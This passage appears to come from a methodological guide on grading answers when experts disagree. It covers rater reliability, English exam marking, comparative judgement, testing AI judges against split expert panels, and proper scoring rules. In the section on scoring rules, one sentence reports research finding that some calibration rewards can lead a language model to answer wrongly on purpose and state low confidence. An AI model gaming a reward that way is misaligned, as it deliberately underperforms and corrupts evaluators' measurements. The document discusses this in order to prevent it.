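| 6 | 0.78 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.897 |

The usual way of calculating the ICC for an average already uses the formula, so the match at fifteen raters does not test it. For smaller groups, the researchers averaged the ICC over the possible groups of each size, and the results were slightly below the predictions. An evaluator can also use the formula to plan the number of raters. Starting from a single-rater ICC of 0.366, she would need six raters to reach 0.75 and sixteen to reach 0.90. This assumes that the new raters are like the old ones and make their mistakes independently.

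Improving the rubric can be much cheaper than hiring more raters. When the researchers dropped the criterion on visual information, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly as high as for six raters with the full rubric. The raters had agreed less on this criterion than on any other, and it had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Low agreement alone would not have justified dropping it. In the rubric for 1914, historians may well disagree most about the most important criterion, the reasons for the weighting.

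The raters' comments suggest why their marks differed. Some couldn't decide between "fair" and "good" because a report fell between the two descriptions. Others complained that a report could earn marks for putting information under headings without handling it well. One said that a report had scored highly without addressing the question. Another pointed out that a report that gave a probability without explaining it could be rated "fair", while one that explained it badly lost marks.

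The researchers recommended at least three raters per report. That may be too few for harder questions that don't come with all the necessary information, such as real intelligence problems or who was responsible for the First World War. Professional graders might be more consistent than these novices, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Why a stable average can be wrong

A rater's mark combines the quality of the answer with two kinds of error:

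mark = quality + error shared by the raters + the rater's own error

Averaging over more raters tends to cancel out their individual errors, so a second panel of the same kind would produce nearly the same average. It doesn't remove the errors they share. If every rater is too generous to reports with neat headings, the average of a hundred raters will be too generous by the same amount, and the ICC will still be excellent.

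The same thing can happen with the invented panel of ten historians, five of whom favour Germany, three shared responsibility and two joint responsibility. Answer B gives the Germany reading and the fourth answer gives joint responsibility, and both deserve 9 out of 10 for their arguments. Suppose each historian withholds the three points for weighting from any answer that doesn't share her own reading. B gets 9 from five historians and 6 from the other five, an average of 7.5. The fourth answer gets 9 from two and 6 from eight, an average of 6.6. A panel of a thousand with the same division would confirm the gap of 0.9 very precisely, but the gap measures only how popular each reading is.

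### The definitive grade in English examinations

School examinations in England supply far more data on marking, because exam boards check their examiners while they work. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the examinations regulator, describes the usual way to check on-screen marking, called seeding. Senior examiners agree marks for some students' answers, and the board mixes these answers into other examiners' work without identifying them. Examiners who give a mark very different from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain.

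In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all from seeded answers. They called the senior examiners' mark "definitive" and estimated a student's chance of receiving the grade that definitive marks would produce. That chance ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. The chance of being within one grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. These figures depend partly on the grade boundaries, because a two-mark difference is more likely to change a grade when the boundaries are close together.

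Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers may have several legitimate marks, while the boards record only one, so it doesn't follow that 48 per cent of the grades in that English qualification were wrong. Counting the other legitimate marks would raise the figures, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing what those marks are. Ofqual, the regulator, accepts in *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* (2018) that there is "not a single, right mark for every answer". It expects examiners always to give the right mark where there is one, and expects good mark schemes and training where there are several.

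The rules for challenging a mark follow the same idea. *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded". A reviewer who would have given a different but equally reasonable mark should leave the original alone. Changing it would give students who ask for a review an unfair advantage over those who don't, according to *Guidance on considering marking errors on a review or appeal*.

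When an MP asked about the quality of marking, Ofqual (2025) referred her to its published research on consistency and gave no newer estimates. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) has more recent figures, but they measure how often exam boards changed marks and grades that schools challenged after the summer 2025 examinations. The boards changed 37 per cent of the reviewed marks at GCSE, which students usually take at 16, and 44 per cent at AS and A level, which they take at 17 and 18. Schools challenged 4.6 per cent of all grades, and the boards changed about a quarter of those, or 1.1 per cent of the total.

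Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors*, asks how many errors remain in unreviewed marks. We can't tell from the review figures, because schools choose which marks to challenge and presumably pick the ones that look wrong. The figures are also a poor guide to which subjects are hard to mark consistently. Reviewers changed the mark in 76 per cent of reviews of one GCSE economics paper but only 17 per cent of reviews of one English language paper. Reviewers should change only errors, so a paper on which examiners often disagree for good reasons could still have a low rate of changed marks.

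### Ranking essays instead of marking them

People may find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to say how many marks each deserves. In *comparative judgement*, judges compare many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a single scale. A common version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each essay a quality q and assumes that

P(essay i beats essay j) = e^qᵢ / (e^qᵢ + e^qⱼ)

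Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, compared this method with ordinary marking and with ranking a whole set of answers. They used 60 answers to each of three AS history questions that asked students to analyse sources. For each question, between 12 and 15 examiners ranked the answers and compared them in pairs. Smaller groups of examiners had already marked the answers.

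Ranking was no more reliable than marking. Examiners' orders correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59 on average when they ranked the answers and 0.57 when they marked them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paired comparisons had a reliability of almost 0.9, but that figure describes an order built from all the judges' choices, so it isn't comparable with the figures for single examiners. When Holmes and colleagues pooled the examiners' judgements for each method, the three orders were very similar, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

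A study by Benton and Gallacher (2018) suggests why comparative judgement seems so reliable. They took the marks that seventeen markers had each given the same set of GCSE English essays, and used them to work out which essay in a pair each marker would have preferred. These simulated comparisons predicted students' results on related tests at least as well as real comparisons did. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from combining many people's views, which an evaluator can also do with ordinary marks.

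Comparative judgement may still save time. Holmes and colleagues estimate that paired comparisons could match the accuracy of double marking in about 12½ minutes per answer instead of up to 30, assuming that marking takes as long as ranking.

The single scale is a weakness on a question like the one about 1914. If followers of Fischer put an essay near the top and followers of Clark put it near the bottom, the model places it in the middle, next to an essay that everyone found mediocre. The model also flags judges whose choices don't fit the general pattern, and researchers may then exclude them. Holmes and colleagues removed one such judge from one of their three analyses. A flagged judge may be careless, but on a panel of historians she could also be the only one who follows McMeekin.

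### Sorting error from legitimate disagreement

In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues investigated why examiners' marks differed. Experienced examiners marked clean copies of some exam papers and reviewed others that already carried marks. They then met to discuss answers that had received a range of marks. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into four types, more than one of which could apply to the same answer.

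| Cause of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error: an examiner breaks the marking rules | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error: an examiner misreads or overlooks something | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty: it is unclear what the student meant | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty: it is unclear what the mark scheme values | 15 | 48 |

One biology student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", but it is the blood vessels that narrow. Examiners who gave the mark had probably spotted the expected word without reading the sentence properly. Another student wrote that glycogen levels "would be a lot lower for the healthy man", and some examiners assumed that "than" was missing before "for", which reverses the meaning. In English, students describing a school event made unrealistic promises, such as an appearance by Rod Stewart, and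 the examiners weren't sure whether a writing test should penalise that. The answers came from papers that schools had challenged, so these problems are probably less common in ordinary marking.

All four types could occur in essays on 1914. A historian may ignore the rubric's rule for half marks or miss a wrong date. She may also have to guess which war an essay refers to. Historians can also disagree about whether the weighting in an argument that neglects long-term causes is well justified.

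Morin and colleagues also found two ways in which the checking itself can hide disagreement. Examiners who could see the original mark tended to keep it. In the English meetings, senior examiners were often reluctant to admit that they had given a mark far from the principal examiner's. An evaluator can guard against both with a procedure like this one:

1. Have each historian mark some of the essays again a few weeks later, without seeing her earlier marks. If her two marks for an essay differ as much as her marks differ from her colleagues', inconsistency may be enough to explain the disagreement.
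2. Ask for written reasons before anyone sees another historian's marks. Each reason should name the criterion and point to a passage in the essay. A wrong date or a missed paragraph will usually come to light here.
3. Hold a discussion in which the most senior historian speaks last. The historians may change a mark if they have misread the essay or the rubric, or if they hear a better argument, but not to reach a compromise. The evaluator keeps the original marks beside the revised ones, with the reason for each change.
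4. Check whether the same historians side together on the disagreements that remain, and whether their marks depend on the reading an essay prefers.

The last step needs many essays. When four historians split two against two on one answer, the same pairs will form on the next evenly split answer one time in three by chance alone. The evidence for the camps in the table of six answers is therefore weak. Chance alone would produce the same pairs on five evenly split answers one time in 81.

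A better test is to give each historian the matched pair of essays used to test the rubric. A historian who gives 9 to one and 6 to the other is responding to the conclusion or something closely tied to it, and her written reasons should help show which.

### When to train raters towards agreement

Training raters is useful when their disagreement has a right answer. Historians should agree on the date of Russia's mobilisation and on what earns half a mark. They can also agree on a rule for ambiguous sentences, such as giving an essay no credit for a meaning the reader has to supply.

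When raters split into two camps, both may not be marking legitimately. A follower of Clark who withholds the points for weighting simply because an essay blames Germany is misapplying the rubric, which asks about the reasons. Training should correct that. A colleague of hers may accept the conclusion as defensible but find the argument weak because it omits the alliances that turned a local war into a European one. A follower of Fischer may think the decisions of July 1914 matter far more. If both can defend their marks from the essay and the rubric, training them to give the same mark would erase a real difference in how historians judge arguments.

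If the lead historian follows Fischer and the evaluator retrains everyone who departs from the lead's marks, kappa, alpha and the ICC will also rise, because the other standards will disappear from the data. Exam boards have good reason to accept some of this loss, because each student needs one grade that doesn't depend on who marked the paper. An evaluator of AI answers can keep every historian's mark and seed the work with essays that have several acceptable grades. She can then report that Answer B received 9 from one camp and 6 from the other, instead of 7.5 from everyone.

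The loss matters more when the marks are used to train an AI judge. Williamson (2026) notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator, that a language model fine-tuned on human marks can learn the bias in them. If the historians' training has already removed Clark's followers from the record, checking the judge against the remaining marks will not reveal what it has failed to learn.

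## Testing an AI judge where experts disagree

Before using an AI judge in place of historians, an evaluator needs to know whether it grades as they would. The usual test is to have several people grade each answer, take the majority or average grade, and measure how closely the judge matches it. This works when each answer has one right grade. If nine historians notice that an essay misdates Russia's mobilisation and the judge misses the error, the judge is wrong.

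When several grades are reasonable, a judge can score poorly on this test for a grade that a competent historian would defend, and can score well by adopting the majority's standard. Averaging the historians' grades adds another problem, because if half of them gave Answer B a 9 and half gave it a 6, a judge that gives it 7.5 has no error even though no historian gave it that grade.

### Picking one grade or ticking every reasonable one

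In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace much of the trouble with testing AI judges to how evaluators ask for grades. Most use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one grade even if she finds two equally reasonable. They could instead ask for her *response set*, which is every grade she considers reasonable.

A simple model links the two. If a criterion has only two grades, yes and no, then

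share who pick yes = share who accept only yes + f × share who accept both

Here f is the probability that a rater who accepts both grades picks "yes" when she has to choose one. With more than two grades, a table of such probabilities replaces f.

A forced choice shows which answer an expert picked, but not whether they would also accept another. If half the historians pick yes, half may accept only yes and half only no, or they may all accept both and pick one at random. Hiring more historians won't help, because both explanations predict the same split however large the panel. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets, meaning the set of answers each expert would accept, only if the task is fully specified. In a fully specified task, every response set has its own option, such as "both grades are defensible".

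The evaluator also has to combine the raters' grades. *Hard* aggregation reduces them to a single verdict, while *soft* aggregation keeps the share of raters behind each grade. Suppose ten historians decide whether an essay gives good reasons for its weighting. Two accept only yes, two accept only no and six accept both. When the six have to choose, one picks yes and five pick no, perhaps because those five would rather withhold a doubtful point than award it.

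| What the historians do | Hard aggregation | Soft aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one grade | No | Yes 0.3, no 0.7 |
| Tick every reasonable grade | Yes and no, if half the panel must accept a grade | Yes 0.8, no 0.8 |

The two shares in the bottom row add up to more than 1 because a historian can tick both grades.

Suppose the ten historians grade ten essays. They split on four in the way just described, and all accept the same single grade on each of the other six. Judge 1 grades those six correctly and accepts both grades on the other four, picking "yes" when it has to choose. Judge 2 gets one of the six wrong and accepts only "no" on the other four. To calculate the squared errors below, the evaluator squares the gap between judge and historians for each grade, adds the two squares and averages the sums over the ten essays.

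| Test | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the majority's forced choice | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Judge 2 |
| Squared error against forced-choice shares | 0.39 | 0.27 | Judge 2 |
| Squared error against response-set shares | 0.03 | 0.47 | Judge 1 |

Judge 2 wins the first two tests, despite making the only real mistake, because it happens to resolve doubtful cases as the historians do, by withholding the point. Soft aggregation alone doesn't correct this. The historians had to choose one answer, so their choices don't show how many of them would have accepted a yes.

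Still, which judge is more useful depends on how the evaluator wants to treat doubtful essays. If she gives the point whenever at least half the historians accept a yes, Judge 1 makes the right decision on all ten essays and Judge 2 on five. If she requires nine historians out of ten, the four doubtful essays lose the point, so Judge 1 is right on six and Judge 2 on nine. Under forced choice, the raters set this threshold without telling her. Guerdan and colleagues want the person who uses the grades to set it.

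The researchers tested the method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. A judge chosen by the usual forced-choice test could perform up to 31 per cent worse than one chosen by their method. In an example from the project's code documentation, posted by Luke Guerdan, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice.

The losses arise because judges resolve the same doubt differently from one another, and so also from people. In an August 2025 draft of the paper, when a judge graded a summary's fluency negatively, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive grade ranged from 10 to 53 per cent, depending on the judge.

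The 31 per cent is a possible loss, not a typical one. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked one grade would also have accepted the other. They repeated the comparison over a range of assumptions taken from the judges' own behaviour. The tasks also involved fairly simple properties, such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The method needs a fixed list of grades, so it is better suited to grading each criterion in the rubric for 1914 separately than to giving a mark on a continuous scale.

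Collecting response sets need not take much extra work. The simplest remedy is to specify the task fully, for instance by adding "both grades are defensible" as an option and telling raters when to use it. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items and use them to estimate f for the rest. According to the documentation, ticking every reasonable grade may be easier than choosing one when there are only two or three options, though it probably takes longer when there are many.

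### Three examiners and 26 AI judges

The marking rules for the Thai bar examination leave grades open to the examiner's judgment. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Bar Council examiners wrote three questions on partnership and company law, with a model answer to each. Forty-two law students and practitioners answered the questions, along with eight AI models, but the researchers didn't tell the examiners that AI models were included. All three examiners then separately graded the same 15 answers, from five of the candidates, without first meeting to align their standards.

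Twenty-six AI judges graded the same 15 answers. For each one, they used the question, the official grading regulation, the model answer and the candidate's answer. Graders following the regulation decide whether the conclusion matches the model answer and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns at most 1 mark out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good.

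The second question concerned the authority of company directors and the protection of outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. In three answers, the candidates reached the right conclusion from the general rule, Section 1023 of the code, but didn't name Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception, which is decisive in the model answer. The regulation has no rule for such an omission. One examiner thought it made the reasoning nearly worthless, while the other two thought the candidates had reasoned well enough without the section number.

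| Answer | Strict examiner | Other two examiners | Average of the three | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 and 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 and 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 and 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between the strict examiner and the other two was much smaller on the other 12 answers, where the strict examiner averaged 5.5 and the others 6.3 and 6.1, so general harshness explains only part of the disagreement. The explanations from Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all mentioned the missing section, so the models had detected it but weighted it differently.

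Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran extra checks on those three judges and compared their agreement with the examiners', using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Answers | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Questions 1 and 3 together | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
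| All except the three contested answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The negative figure means the examiners disagreed about question 2 more than chance would produce. Where the regulation was explicit, they were about as consistent as the AI judges. Most of the difference between the overall figures, 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the AI judges, comes from three answers on which the examiners were split between two views and the AI judges mostly agreed on one. An evaluator who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the AI judges were better graders.

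Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the three contested answers an average mark of 5 or more, which put them in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came near the strict examiner, but it marked inconsistently and did not reproduce the strict reading either. It gave one of the three answers 5.5, and its marks over all 15 answers had a correlation of only 0.22 with the strict examiner's.

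Stronger models were no more likely to adopt it. The eight models that had taken the exam scored between 8 and 20 out of 30, but as judges, seven were in the majority group and the eighth was in the middle.

Some of the judges compromised rather than fully siding with the majority. On the first contested answer, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro called the reasoning acceptable, while the lenient examiners called it good and the strict one called it unusable. The usual test rewards such compromises because it compares a judge's marks with the examiners' average. On the three contested answers, each of these judges was closer to that average than any examiner was, even though no examiner gave any of the answers a mark between 2 and 6. A developer who chose the judge closest to the average would therefore reject the strict reading without having considered it.

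The judges also agreed partly because they shared the same documents. Without the regulation, the three judges' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and without the model answer it fell to 0.47. A question like the one about 1914 has no official model answer, so AI judges may agree less on it than they did here.

The study is small. When the researchers resampled the 15 answers, the 95 per cent interval for the examiners' alpha ran from −0.09 to 0.71, and the interval for the difference between this and the AI judges' alpha ran from 0.03 to 0.76. The number of judges on each side depends on the cut-offs, since the three in the middle would count as strict if the strict range extended to an average of 5. All the important disagreement came from one omission on one question in one area of Thai law.

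The "minority" is also a single person. Another panel of three might have had two strict examiners, and these three never discussed their marks, so nobody knows whether the strict one would have changed their mind. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that the regulation permits both readings, and its text seems to support them. But they didn't give the AI judges examples of strict marking, which might have led some of the judges to mark strictly too. The study is good evidence that AI judges can agree closely while missing a view that a qualified examiner holds, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

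### When AI judges agree with one another

If AI judges tend to share a standard, their agreement is poor evidence that the standard is right. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer, and the researchers calculated the average correlation between pairs of graders.

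| Criterion | Two AI judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |

On language and hallucinations, which the researchers class as subjective, AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. They agreed with people most on task quality, which depends on requirements that a grader can verify. People agreed no more on hallucinations than on language, though it is a little odd to class hallucinations as subjective, since an invented fact is wrong whoever reads it.

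The comparison is fair only because Mukherjee and colleagues measured judges and people in the same way. A judge usually agrees more closely with the average of three people's scores than with any one person's, because the average is more reliable. On task quality, using the average raises the judges' correlation with people from 0.42 to 0.52. Comparing 0.52 with the 0.47 correlation between two people would wrongly suggest that the judges agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. To avoid this, the researchers compared both judges and people with one person at a time. When they used an average, they left one person out and compared that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

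Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem, because averaging leaves their shared errors in place. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger groups of judges converged on the judges' common view rather than the human one. On a separate set of health questions, fine-tuning three models on human ratings and preferences made them use more of the scale but raised their average correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13.

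These results don't show whether the AI judges or the people were right. The AI judges may have identified problems that the people missed. But a developer who cites agreement among AI judges as proof of quality hasn't tested that claim against human judgments.

### Literal judges and interpretive answers

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how a judge's standard can differ. The study used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. For each excerpt, five AI models each wrote one sentence explaining what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, then scored all 3,560 sentences on faithfulness, correctness, coherence, harmfulness and stereotyping.

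People rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each. A single rater's marks were only fairly reliable, with an intraclass correlation between 0.49 and 0.55, but averaging three raters' marks raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

The judge's ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking, but with only five models, chance could easily produce that. The judge and people disagreed sharply on some individual sentences. When an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that she was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because she had never stated her astonishment. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model turned into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that 5, and people gave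 it 2.22.

Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised inference and rewarded wording that stayed close to the source. Different instructions may explain part of the gap, since the judge scored faithfulness while the people scored accuracy and nuance. The judge's coherence score didn't help distinguish between individual sentences either, because 59 of the 60 got full marks. Still, a judge that penalises inference would be a poor grader of essays on 1914, because inference is a large part of a historian's job. For example, a historian may infer from the blank cheque that Berlin accepted the risk of a European war, which goes beyond the literal words of the promise.

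Han and colleagues suggest using AI judges to eliminate weak models and having people choose among the rest. In their data, the judge and the people ranked the same two models lowest. But that would happen by chance one time in ten, and one of the two models often stopped mid-sentence, which a judge can spot without any interpretive skill.

On some material, experts agree so little that their judgments provide little to test an AI judge against. In *Selective Reception*, Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026) studied commentaries on Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi whose commentary on the Torah hints at mystical teachings without explaining them. AI models turned each passage into a map of concepts and the relations between them. Two scholars of the tradition then judged whether each of 147 relations was correct, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.18).

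Naming the relations caused much of the difficulty. A commentator might identify a divine attribute with one of the ten divine powers of Kabbalah, or merely associate the two, and deciding which requires interpretation. When Miller and colleagues had two AI judges check a larger set of relations, 61 per cent of the cases that only one judge flagged concerned the relation's name, and only 12 per cent were outright inventions. The scholars' low kappa may exaggerate their disagreement, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the grades are the same. The two AI judges had a kappa of 0.36 but agreed on about 90 per cent of the relations by another of the paper's measures.

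The researchers also tested the AI judges on the 60 relations where the scholars agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the scholars with a kappa of 0.35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a kappa of 0.04, barely better than chance. Gemini was nevertheless the judge for all the study's main accuracy scores, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for different models. Miller and colleagues treat these scores as useful for comparing models under one judge, but not as measures of historical accuracy. With agreement so close to chance, however, Gemini could also have ranked the models wrongly.

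Gemini's poor result can't be due to the scholars' disagreement, because the test left out the relations they disagreed about. A judge can fail on settled items, contested items or both, and a single agreement figure doesn't show which.

### A validation procedure

An evaluator who wants to use an AI judge on essays about 1914 could test it as follows.

1. Recruit historians with rival readings and have them grade a sample of essays separately, one criterion at a time. Each should give her own grade, tick any others she finds reasonable and write down her reasons.
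2. Remove errors through the discussion procedure used for human raters, then sort the grades before running any AI judge. A grade is settled if every historian accepts it and nobody accepts another. The rest are contested, including any on which a lone historian can defend her view from the essay and the rubric.
3. On the settled grades, compare the judge with one historian at a time, and compare the historians with one another in the same way. A judge that does clearly worse than a historian here isn't ready to use, whatever it does elsewhere.
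4. On the contested grades, compare the judge with each camp separately and report every result. Ask it for its response set as well as its preferred grade.
5. Describe each camp's standard to the judge and ask it to grade by that standard. Include the matched essays that defend different readings with equal care, to check that it is applying the standard and not just favouring a conclusion.

Suppose the sample produces 70 settled grades and 30 contested ones, and that on each contested grade the followers of Fischer say yes where the followers of Clark say no, or the reverse. An invented judge gets these results:

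| Comparison | Matches |
|---|---|
| Settled grades | 66 of 70 |
| Contested grades, followers of Fischer | 27 of 30 |
| Contested grades, followers of Clark | 3 of 30 |

If most of the panel follow Fischer, this judge scores 93 per cent on the usual test. It scores 96 per cent if the test accepts any grade that either camp defends. Neither of these high scores shows that Clark's followers would reject nine out of ten of the judge's contested grades.

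A judge could match each camp on 15 of the 30 by guessing, so an even split doesn't show that it is fair. The fifth step helps to tell whether it was guessing. If the judge can reproduce both camps' grades when given their standards, the evaluator can run it once under each standard and keep both marks. If it can reproduce only Fischer's, she can still use it for the settled grades, but historians who follow Clark will have to mark the contested ones. Adding more AI judges to the panel is worthwhile only if at least one of them can reproduce the grades that the first could not.

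## Scoring stated uncertainty when no fact will settle the question

A human or AI judge can decide whether Answer B gives good reasons for preferring one reading of 1914 to another. But B also gives the readings probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, which need a different kind of score. Weather forecasters have long had formulas that score probabilities against what happened, but these can't be applied here because no future event will show who was chiefly responsible for the war.

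### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A better forecaster, also calibrated, says 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest.

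The *Brier score* tells these two forecasters apart. It takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For n yes-or-no forecasts,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.21, and the better one scores 0.09.

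The Brier score also gives the forecaster no reason to misstate her belief. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is p but states q. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, which comes from the uncertainty of the weather. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. If she believes 70 per cent, her average penalty is 0.21 for saying so, 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50 per cent. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between q and x, it would average 0.42 for honesty and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do best to exaggerate.

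Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution she believes in, and *strictly proper* if no other statement does as well. The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper:

logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If something happens that a forecaster called impossible, her Brier penalty for that forecast is 1, but her logarithmic penalty is infinite.

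A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only when the forecaster doesn't choose the event being forecast. A language model that writes an answer and then states its confidence in that answer is choosing the event. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that some rewards can lead such a model to answer wrongly on purpose and report low confidence. The model can't do this if the grader fixes the list of readings in advance.

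### What the probability is a probability of

A forecast of rain tomorrow will be settled by tomorrow night. There is a true answer to what Bethmann Hollweg expected Russia to do, but documents may not reveal it. The claim that Germany was chiefly responsible for the First World War may have no answer until someone chooses a standard of responsibility.

Even the requirement that B's three probabilities add up to 100 per cent depends on that choice. By a single standard, Germany can't be chiefly responsible if no power stands out. But someone who thinks that Germany did most to cause the war, and that all the powers deserve equal blame, can accept both readings without contradiction. A grader should therefore fix the standard before asking for probabilities. If she converts Answer C's "equally good" into a third for each reading, she is adding her own interpretation, since C may mean that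 all three are right in their own way.

If she still wants to score the numbers, she needs a substitute for the missing event.

### The opinion of a randomly chosen historian

Historians do hold readings, and which reading a randomly chosen one holds is an event. With several readings, the quadratic penalty for one draw is

penalty = Σ (q(r) − x(r))²

where q(r) is the probability the answer gives to reading r, and x(r) is 1 for the reading that the chosen historian holds and 0 for the others. This is the Brier score for more than two outcomes, and it runs from 0 to 2.

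The table applies this to the invented panel. It includes the fourth answer from earlier, which gives 60 per cent to joint responsibility and 20 per cent to each of the others.

| The chosen historian holds | Chance | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| Shared responsibility | 0.3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| Joint responsibility | 0.2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
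| Expected quadratic penalty | | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Expected logarithmic penalty | | infinite | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.39 |

The scoring penalizes A heavily for its certainty, as a grader worried about overconfidence would want. But C, which reflects no weighing of the evidence, scores within 0.05 of B. If the grader scored against only one historian drawn from the panel, C would beat B half the time, so she should average over the whole panel. The fourth answer scores worse than C because few of the panel share its conclusion.

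An answer that reproduces the panel's split has the lowest expected penalty, regardless of the evidence. The rule therefore rewards skill at predicting the panel's opinions, which is different from skill at getting the interpretation right.

The difference between scoring against expert opinion and scoring against the truth matters most when most experts are wrong. Suppose eight of ten historians think Bethmann Hollweg expected Russia to stay out of the war. One answer gives that view a probability of 80 per cent, and another, after a closer look at the evidence, gives it 30 per cent. Scored against a randomly chosen historian with the yes-or-no Brier formula, their expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.41. If a diary then turned up in which he plainly expected Russia to fight, the penalties scored against it would be 0.64 and 0.09. A model trained on the panel's opinions would have learned to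 give the 80 per cent answer, even though it was the less accurate one.

B's "50 per cent" could mean the share of historians who hold a reading or how strongly the evidence supports it. A reader who mistakes the first for the second is misled even if the share is exact. The grader can avoid some of this confusion by asking for the two numbers separately, and she can score the share against a survey.

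### A later or better-informed panel

A grader could ask what historians would think after reading more or arguing longer, rather than what they think now. This gives a careful dissenter a chance to be right. An answer in 1961 that gave Germany most of the responsibility would probably have scored badly against the views of historians that year, but much better against the views of historians in the 1980s.

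A panel can become better informed in a few days, whereas waiting twenty years to score an answer is impractical. The raters of philosophical critiques in LMCA revised some of their ratings after discussing them. According to Cooper and colleagues, a rater could add a new rating if a colleague pointed out something she had overlooked, such as another way to interpret the text. She recorded what had prompted the change, and the original rating stayed in the dataset. A grader could have historians follow the same procedure and score an answer's probabilities against their views after the discussion.

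How the panel chooses which ratings to reconsider can also bias the result. Cooper, the main rater, checked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it gives her no reason to recheck a rating when she and the models made the same mistake.

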